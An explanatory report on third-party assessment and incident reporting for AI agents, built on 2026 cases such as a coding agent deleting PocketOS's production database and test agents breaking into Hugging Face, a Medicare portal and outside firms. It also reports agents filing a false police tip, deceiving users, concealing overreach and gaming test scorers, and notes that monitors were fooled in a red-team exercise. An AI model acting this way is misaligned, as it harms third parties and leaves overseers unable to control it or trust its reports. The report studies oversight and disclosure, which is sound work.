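# Independent assessment and incident reporting for AI agents in real-world use

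## What are AI agents, third-party assessments and incident reports?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. Businesses and private users have agents write software, buy goods and manage files, and agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). Because an agent acts on live systems, a mistake can do damage before anyone looks at its output. Two practices deal with such mistakes. In an independent assessment, people from outside the company behind an agent examine both the agent and the company. In incident reporting, someone who knows of a failure reports it to an organisation that can act on it or learn from it.

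A case from April 2026 is typical of the small failures that these practices have to deal with. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent encountered a credential mismatch, searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The command deleted the volume that held the live database, along with the backups, and the whole sequence took nine seconds.

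The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on the company's blog. Railway also changed its interface to delay every deletion by 48 hours so that customers can undo it.

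### Who answers for what an agent does

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines agents in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) as systems that create content but also autonomously carry out complex tasks and make decisions as conditions change. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is joint guidance from three other US agencies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most other sources use "AI". It defines an agent as a system with at least one generative model and scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic made the model and Cursor made the scaffolding.

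The developer is the company that trains the model, here Anthropic. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work, here PocketOS. Affected parties are everyone else whose systems, money, data or safety the agent affects. Here they are the rental firms, the drivers at their counters, and Railway, on whose servers the agent acted. Cursor fits none of these labels neatly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, for instance by adding tool use, so Cursor might qualify.

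Each company controlled a different factor in the failure. Anthropic shaped the model's tendencies, and Cursor wrote the instructions and guardrails around it. Railway determined what a token permitted and whether a deletion needed confirmation. PocketOS kept the token in a file and had no recent backup of its own elsewhere. TechSpot noted in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model. He wrote that every Railway token carried full authority. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Neither man is a neutral witness. Cursor and Anthropic had accepted no blame when Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

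On either account, a token with narrower permissions, a confirmation step that the agent could not complete by itself, or a model that paused for human input would probably have prevented the loss. Examining only the model or only the hosting service would therefore have missed much of what went wrong.

### Kinds of assessment

Assessment is the broadest term. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it, or that checks whether a specific claim about them is true.

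Assessments differ first in who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, a company examines its own systems and practices. Railway had done some of this. When Crane told its chief executive about the deletion, the chief executive replied in part, "We have evals for this" (evals are tests). In a second-party assessment, a customer examines a supplier. PocketOS would have done one if, before giving Cursor access to its code, it had tested on a dummy database whether the product's guardrails blocked a deletion. Few small firms have the time or skill for this, and Brundage and colleagues expect shared independent assessments to spare customers much of the work. A third-party assessment is carried out by a body that neither built nor deploys the system. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models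 before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

Assessments also differ in what the assessor does. In AI companies, an *evaluation* usually means a test of what a system can do or tends to do. An evaluator might put an agent into a copy of a hosting account a hundred times, leave a powerful access token in a file, and count how often the agent uses it. An *audit* checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quoted it, describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying live systems. An auditor would ask whether those guardrails exist, whether they cover a command sent straight to a hosting company's interface, and whether Cursor's staff test them as often as company policy requires. Answering the last question requires internal records, which is why Brundage and colleagues include secure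 access to non-public information in their definition of a frontier AI audit (an audit of a company at or near the leading edge of AI).

An *investigation* looks for the causes of something that has already happened. Transport safety boards, for example, examine crashes and recommend changes. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a similar board for AI in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. One activity can also lead to another. For example, Brundage and colleagues want a serious incident to trigger a fresh review of the company's earlier audit.

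### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely shared definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
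- violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, whereas an AI incident has already caused it. The OECD's public monitor classed the PocketOS deletion as an incident because the harm had already happened (*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026).

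NIST, NSA and CISA define a *control incident* by the agent's conduct. It is an occurrence in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. A *near miss* is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

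Small changes to the PocketOS case show how much these definitions differ. If the 48-hour delay had already applied and Crane had undone the deletion within a minute, there would have been no real harm, and the event would be at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Under the US agencies' definitions, it would most likely still be a control incident, because the agent had gone seriously outside its task. If the agent had found the token and then stopped to ask, the event would look more like a near miss.

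"Uninstructed" also excludes cases where an agent obeys an attacker's hidden command, known as prompt injection, because the agent is following instructions in the agencies' sense, even though its operator never gave them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses one such weakness, EchoLeak, in which a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. The OECD would class it as at least a hazard. *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), proposes two categories: attacks on AI systems, which would include EchoLeak, and harm from misuse or malfunction, which would include PocketOS. This split suits cybersecurity teams, who already have procedures for attacks, but it suits agents less well because a hijacked agent is the target of one event and the cause of the next. Laws on incident reporting use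 different definitions again.

### Sharing, reporting and response

In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incident response, partly to find gaps in existing cybersecurity guidance. Workshop slides from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body of leading AI developers, separated three activities, although people often use "reporting" for everything that happens after a failure. The table follows FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

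| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Two-way or many-way | One-way, typically from industry to an authority | Two-way or many-way |
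| Main actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, and Railway recovered the data. Both actions count as response. Abdelwahab's blog post, which gives advice on tokens and deletions, comes close to information sharing. Crane's post reached a large audience but was not an incident report in the FMF's sense, which requires formal notification to a designated government body.

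The FMF also warned against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. This seems clearly right, since notifying a regulator does not restore a lost database. It warned too against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and against sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident. These warnings are reasonable, though they come from a body whose members would have to do the reporting. Reporting that runs only from industry to authorities leaves out people such as the rental firms, who may be the first to notice a problem. NIST, NSA and CISA take a wider view. They advise organisations to open channels for reports from affected third parties, and under the heading "Report" they include coordinating with those parties and publishing information, as well as notifying government.

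CSET distinguishes three kinds of incident reporting. Under *mandatory reporting*, regulations require organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Under *voluntary reporting*, an agency or professional group invites reports and often publishes guidelines for them, but nobody has to report. In *citizen reporting*, members of the public, journalists and watchdog organisations document incidents themselves.

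The PocketOS case entered the public record by the last route. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, based its entry on press coverage, including *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). That article dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. The AI-generated text of the OECD's entry lists significant data loss, although Railway later recovered the data. Small errors like these are to be expected when nobody with inside knowledge has filed a report. Voluntary schemes have problems too. CSET found that those in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It concluded that each arrangement is inadequate alone and recommended using all three together.

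*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven choices in designing a reporting system: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, how far the risk must have materialised, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. A scheme could, for instance, require reports of serious harm and accept voluntary, anonymous reports of near misses.

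### How assessment and reporting feed each other

Assessments are meant to find failures before they do harm, and incident reports show which failures they missed. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but an older route through its programming interface did not, and the agent used that route. Whatever tests Railway's chief executive had in mind had not closed that gap. Abdelwahab describes only tests of Railway's own built-in agent, which could hardly reveal what somebody else's agent would do with a stray token. After the incident, it is easy to write the missing test, which would attempt a deletion by every available route and check whether each one can be undone. If the incident stays private, other companies won't learn from it that they need this test.

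The two kinds of evidence also make up for each other's weaknesses. Evaluators know how many times they ran an agent, so they can estimate how often it goes wrong, but only in situations they thought to set up. Incident reports cover situations nobody planned, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended well. A rise in reports may mean only that more people are using agents or reporting incidents. Reports of near misses are still useful because they reveal weak controls before a loss occurs.

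Both depend on the same records. Ezell and colleagues trace agent incidents to three sorts of cause: the way people built the system, the context in which it ran, and errors in how the agent handled its task. All three are plausible in the PocketOS case. Cursor's guardrails did not stop the command, the token was far too powerful, and the agent apparently treated a deletion as limited to the staging environment when it was not. To test such explanations an investigator needs three groups of records:

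- activity logs, which hold the prompts, the material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions;
- system documentation, including the exact model version and a history of changes;
- details of the tools, such as what they allowed, how the agent gained access and what state they were in.

An evaluator who wants to recreate the failure as a test needs much the same information, but no single party holds all of it. Developers and deployers may have reasoning logs that outsiders never see, while users may be the only ones who know which accounts and permissions they gave the agent. Public databases, which rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, generally have none of these records.

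Crane instead published an explanation that he had asked the agent to write after the deletion, which he called a confession. It is weak evidence of cause, since a model can produce a plausible but false account of its behaviour. Reasoning recorded before the command would be better evidence, but Ezell and colleagues caution that even this does not always match the process that produced the action.

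Someone also has to arrange in advance for records to be kept. A speaker's abstract that NIST (2026) published for the May workshop lists prompt logs among the things responders must have in place before an incident. Storage costs and privacy are reasons to keep less. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they kept nothing unless the law required it, so a full investigation of an incident at such a customer may be impossible.

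## Which agent incidents are known, and how did they come to light?

PocketOS's founder knew within minutes that an agent had deleted his database. Most of the other main agent incidents of 2026 took weeks or months to surface. They happened while developers were training or testing their models, when agents left their test environments and acted on other people's live systems.

The table lists the main cases in roughly chronological order. The third column gives the date when the company running the agent noticed each one.

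| Case | Happened (2026) | Company noticed | Affected party told | Public learned | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's database (commercial use) | 24 April | Within minutes | Railway within ten minutes; the rental firms found out for themselves on 25 April | 25 April | PocketOS, the deployer |
| Google's Gemini and three companies (test) | May | Late July at the latest | No date given | 18 September | Apparently Irregular, the outside evaluator; a newspaper told the public |
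| Anthropic's visa applications (test) | One in May, nineteen in August | October at the latest | October at the latest | October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations (test) | June in at least one case | About 23 July | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal (training and testing) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face (test) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the intrusion), 21 July (OpenAI's part) | Hugging Face found the intrusion, OpenAI its source |
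| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police (test) | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October | Anthropic |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. OpenAI says the agents went looking for material to help with their test tasks on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and compromised parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can also use.

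Hugging Face published a post about the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI staff began investigating an alert about unusual activity inside its research network, and a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. It took evidence from both companies to connect the two events. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July.

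OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. It took the service offline and added restrictions, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents accessed the public internet again. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, later investigated the agents' behaviour.

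### The Australian Medicare portal

The Hugging Face incident prompted OpenAI to review older activity across billions of training and evaluation runs. By 12 August, its security team had documented a case from June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia, an agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

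OpenAI reported the incident to Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about it on 24 September.

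The announcement came 98 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 55 days to document the case and another 29 to write to the agency, and the Australian government took the last 14. A message to a named security contact might have shortened the government's part. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. It had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

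Albanese also said that the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. But OpenAI had told Services Australia by email two weeks earlier that the model created "a small test file on the server". The internal timeline became public only because a senator asked for the correspondence and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it on 23 November.

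### One evaluator and several developers

The company Irregular tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers. In some of its tests, models that were supposed to work offline could reach the internet. Anthropic discovered this after OpenAI's announcement, when it reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Three of its models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three outside organisations after being told that their environment was simulated. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). It notified the organisations, two of which had not known that anyone had been in their systems, and went public on 30 July.

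The exact dates are less clear. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar places one of the incidents in June and treats 23 July as the day Anthropic became aware of the problem. The office asks whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw anything odd before then, such as unexpected network traffic. Casar had asked the same question in August, but Anthropic's reply did not address it.

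In May, Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies during a test run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the exercise involved a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. Irregular said through a spokesperson that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, the day the Wall Street Journal reported them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only because the newspaper had asked for comment.

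Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that the model stopped in all three instances once it recognised that the companies were real, and that Google had made sure the companies were told. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) includes her statement but doesn't give the date they were told, so it is unclear how long they went without knowing.

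Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents linked to Irregular, which said the same issue caused the Gemini case and those at other developers. If someone had spotted the fault in May and warned Irregular's other clients, Anthropic's June incident might not have happened.

### Forms sent to real authorities

On 9 October Anthropic published a further set of cases, this time from ordinary evaluations and internal use as well as security tests. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it wrote in the police tip form that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the message as spam and nobody investigated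 it.

According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, so better monitoring would have helped in Philadelphia. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew for about a month and did not write to the affected parties, so a deadline for notifying them would have helped in Canberra.

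The visa applications came from a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident as the US agencies define one. The police tip is harder to classify, because Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

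Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and ranks these cases well below the company's July incidents. That is fair on the known facts, though a spam filter helped limit the impact. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders can therefore compare its account with another only where the affected party has commented publicly, as the Philadelphia police and the State Department did.

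### Who noticed, and why then

Developers found most of these incidents, usually by rereading old records, and Hugging Face's discovery prompted much of that rereading. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its transcripts. The same incident led OpenAI to search its older runs, where it found the Medicare case. Irregular warned developers in the same fortnight. OpenAI would probably have found the problem in its own network anyway, since its monitoring raised the alert of 19 July without Hugging Face's help. But it linked the problem to an outside victim more quickly because the victim had already investigated.

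Hugging Face was unusual in noticing its incident. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had noticed nothing, and Services Australia seems to have learned of its breach from the daily check of its inbox. Philadelphia's police had received the false tip but had no reason to think an AI had written it. Journalists discovered none of the test incidents in the table, although the Wall Street Journal made one of them public.

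### Agents in commercial use

When an agent destroys something its owner needs, the owner finds out quickly. In the PocketOS case, a public post appeared about a day after the deletion. *9 seconds*, a proposal for accident reports on agents by the former financial regulator mhsu2112, reconstructs the case from public material alone, with the help of AI models. The reconstruction agrees with founder Jer Crane's first-hand account on the main points. It adds that a person or an automated script holding the same token could have deleted the same data. On this view, the weakness already existed, and the agent reached it faster and without being instructed to go near it.

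An agent made by Replit, a company that sells coding tools, reportedly ran destructive commands on the live data of a business called SaaStr during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly made an unauthorised purchase of $31.43 despite a safety protocol. Both incidents appear in the AI Incident Database.

The test incidents are poor evidence of how often similar incidents happen to customers. OpenAI's agents were running without the safeguards it applies to its products, they had been instructed to break into systems, and the model most responsible was never on sale. OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That may well be right, but it is the company's own judgement, and those guardrails were not in place during the tests.

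Tests can show what a model may do when something blocks its task. In a training run in May, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that it could not open, and it tried to get around the restriction on internet access. In an evaluation, Anthropic's model used a real form when the practice one would not load. At PocketOS, an agent working for a paying customer looked for another credential when one did not match. Three cases cannot establish a rate, but they make it hard to dismiss the behaviour as a product of artificial tests. Customers also use Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

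PBS reported that Anthropic defended its testing by saying it happens before release "precisely because we don't yet know" what a model can do. This is a good reason to run dangerous tests, but it does not explain why the tests had a working internet connection.

Record-keeping also helps explain why a large share of the known incidents happened in tests. Developers keep records of their tests and can search them months later, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, while a customer's records may be scattered or already deleted. If an agent quietly enters a stranger's system on a customer's behalf and breaks nothing, there might be nobody who has both a reason to investigate and the records needed to discover the intrusion.

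### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for incidents inside the companies before any of the test cases had become public. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how their staff used agents and how the companies monitored those agents. One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving AI to test the company's monitoring software. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

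The report documented 44 incidents in which agents took steps that were clearly against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives their origins:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of the companies' models;
- 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that a developer publishes about a new model;
- 3 came from an OpenAI blog post;
- 2 came from participating companies that shared them anonymously.

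The evaluator found 18 of the incidents, and developers supplied the other 26. METR believes that most of the 24 public cases happened in real use rather than in tests. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

METR graded each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how hard it tried to conceal this. A Claude model did the finer scoring. Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both to some degree. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if the companies had applied it.

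METR concluded from this and other evidence that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. Agents routinely deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks or to appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

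The 44 incidents are a selection, so the totals for each company are a poor basis for comparing companies. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept only the most interesting. Nothing in the public part of the collection came from Google or Meta, although both took part in the assessment. Anthropic's large share most likely reflects how much it publishes, and a company that disclosed less would look better in this list.

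METR also could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had failed to catch or chosen not to report. There are hints of such incidents. In a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), a senator asks how OpenAI failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. The senator also cites an OpenAI employee, quoted in Time, who said that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". The remark is anonymous and third-hand, but it is consistent with the early warnings that OpenAI has since acknowledged. Those warnings date from May and after, too late for METR's report, which covered February and March.

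### Databases built from press reports

Anyone without METR's access has to rely largely on public collections of incident reports. The AI Incident Database groups news articles and other reports under numbered incidents, and lists who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. The OECD's monitor is also based on news coverage, and its summaries are written by AI. Both are good at recording events with a visible victim who is willing to talk, such as the losses at PocketOS and SaaStr. They also preserve accounts that no company wrote.

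The amount of coverage is a poor measure of harm. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists 34 reports for a November 2025 case in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state reportedly used the company's coding agent for espionage, and five for the Replit case. The espionage case also differs in kind because people directed the agent to attack, but a simple count of "agent incidents" includes both. Enkrypt AI warns readers of its newer Agent Incident Registry that its "counts track who publishes".

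Automation also introduces errors. For example, in August the OECD's monitor covered both OpenAI's and Anthropic's security tests in a single entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), although they were separate events with different causes and victims. The entry's explanation of why it counts as an incident or a hazard begins by describing what the news article is about. The OECD adds a disclaimer that the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

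Delay is a more serious weakness of press-based databases. Gemini's intrusions and the first visa application happened in May, and the Medicare breach and at least one of Anthropic's intrusions happened in June. Such a database would have listed none of them at the end of June, because journalists had nothing to report yet. A jump in entries between July and October would reflect when companies disclosed incidents, but could easily be mistaken for a sudden change in how agents behave.

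## Why might a company's assessment of its own agents not be enough?

Most of what the public knows about the test incidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose agents caused them. Critics have three worries about relying on such companies to assess themselves. A company may be dishonest about what it finds, it may be honest but miss things, or it may be honest and thorough but outsiders can't confirm it. People often confuse these worries, although they need different remedies. Penalties might deter dishonesty, but they won't help a company see what it has missed, and neither penalties nor better tests let outsiders check the result.

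### What companies disclose about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates that AI research tools had found. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task without supervision, plan its own steps towards a broad goal, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions. It also had to show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches a year or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The public had to be able to use it for general tasks without programming skills.

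Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public information available by the end of 2025. Eight of the fields concerned safety, which makes 240 safety entries in all, and for 135 of them the researchers found nothing. Among the 30 agents:

- 25 had no published results from internal safety tests;
- 23 had no information about third-party testing;
- 3 had documented third-party testing (Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex);
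- 4 had a system card for the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

The shortage of agent-level system cards matters because most of these agents run on a model that another company built. Tests of the model alone can't show what happens once it has tools, memory and a customer's password.

Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was among the most autonomous agents in the index. Once a user sends a request, they have little opportunity to intervene while Comet carries it out. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or third-party testing of Comet. HubSpot, which lets businesses build their own agents, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its system, but did not publish the method or the results.

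An empty entry means that the researchers could find no published tests, though the company may still have run some. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index also leaves out agents that developers use only internally, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved such agents.

### The incentive to release and to look safe

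A company earns money by releasing agents and loses money if it delays a release or gets a reputation for danger. The employees who judge an agent's safety work for the people who want to sell it. Critics infer that, even if nobody lies, companies will tend to decide doubtful cases in favour of release and will give bad news less prominence than good. Brundage and colleagues compare self-assessment to companies "checking their own homework", a practice with a mixed record in other industries.

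The best numbers on this question are about developers' promises. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how openly developers change these promises. Zhu collected every public version that could be found of twelve developers' frameworks, traced individual commitments through twelve revisions, and compared the changes with what each developer had announced. Four of the revisions, all by xAI, were not announced.

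The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. For 252 of them (64%), the developer's account did not make clear both what had changed and in which direction. The account mentioned the general kind of commitment involved in 134 of these cases and omitted even that in the other 118. By this standard, 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment went unannounced, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind had defined a threshold partly by AI progress at twice its earlier rate. It dropped that figure in a revision whose announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI made its commitment to continue outside research and government access discretionary, and did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes.

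Zhu also found that three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure overstates the trend because it leaves out the 173 new commitments that developers added in the same revisions. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the people who write a list of changes may simply be proud of what they have added.

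The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found a similar retreat. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. No company scored above a C+, and three failed. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

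The institute has views of its own, and two of its indicators reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A weaker pledge does not make any test result false, but it shows that a company that sets its own pass mark can lower it when competitors make the old one hard to keep.

### What outsiders can check

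A company that assesses its own agents usually also decides what to test and what to publish. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents they studied had reported scores on capability tests, often without any published safety evaluation. When a safety evaluation is missing, readers can't tell whether the company never ran one or ran one and withheld poor results.

The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official company reports were true, and it concedes that it could not always tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Its reviewers found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. When outsiders test a model, the developer often pays them, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. This gives readers another reason to want to see the underlying evidence, though payment does not prove bias, since companies also pay their financial auditors.

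OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident was unusually long, at 37 pages, but Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it leaves out the prompt researchers gave the agents. Without the prompt, outsiders cannot judge how far the instructions encouraged what followed. The account also contains no code and none of the agents' real messages, whereas Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its own systems a month earlier. Outside investigators supplied some of what was missing, including evidence that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool the program scoring their test.

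Members of Congress have also had trouble getting answers. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they told Anthropic they were deeply concerned by its "unwillingness" to provide the information they had requested.

Even an invited outsider may have to accept the company's terms. METR discloses in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that each participating company could redact its non-public information, and could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of that information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

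### Blind spots

When the people who build a system and those who test it work for the same company, they tend to share assumptions about where the danger lies. If none of them thinks a part of the business is risky, they won't test it, so even an honest assessment can be wrong.

In February 2026, for example, Anthropic published a report that rated the risks posed by its models as very low. It had not considered the platforms where contractors chat with its models to provide training feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those conversations lacked a safeguard that the company used elsewhere. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it has raised its rating for February from very low to low and now thinks it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind. An outside tip in April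 had already alerted it to a separate failure on the same platforms.

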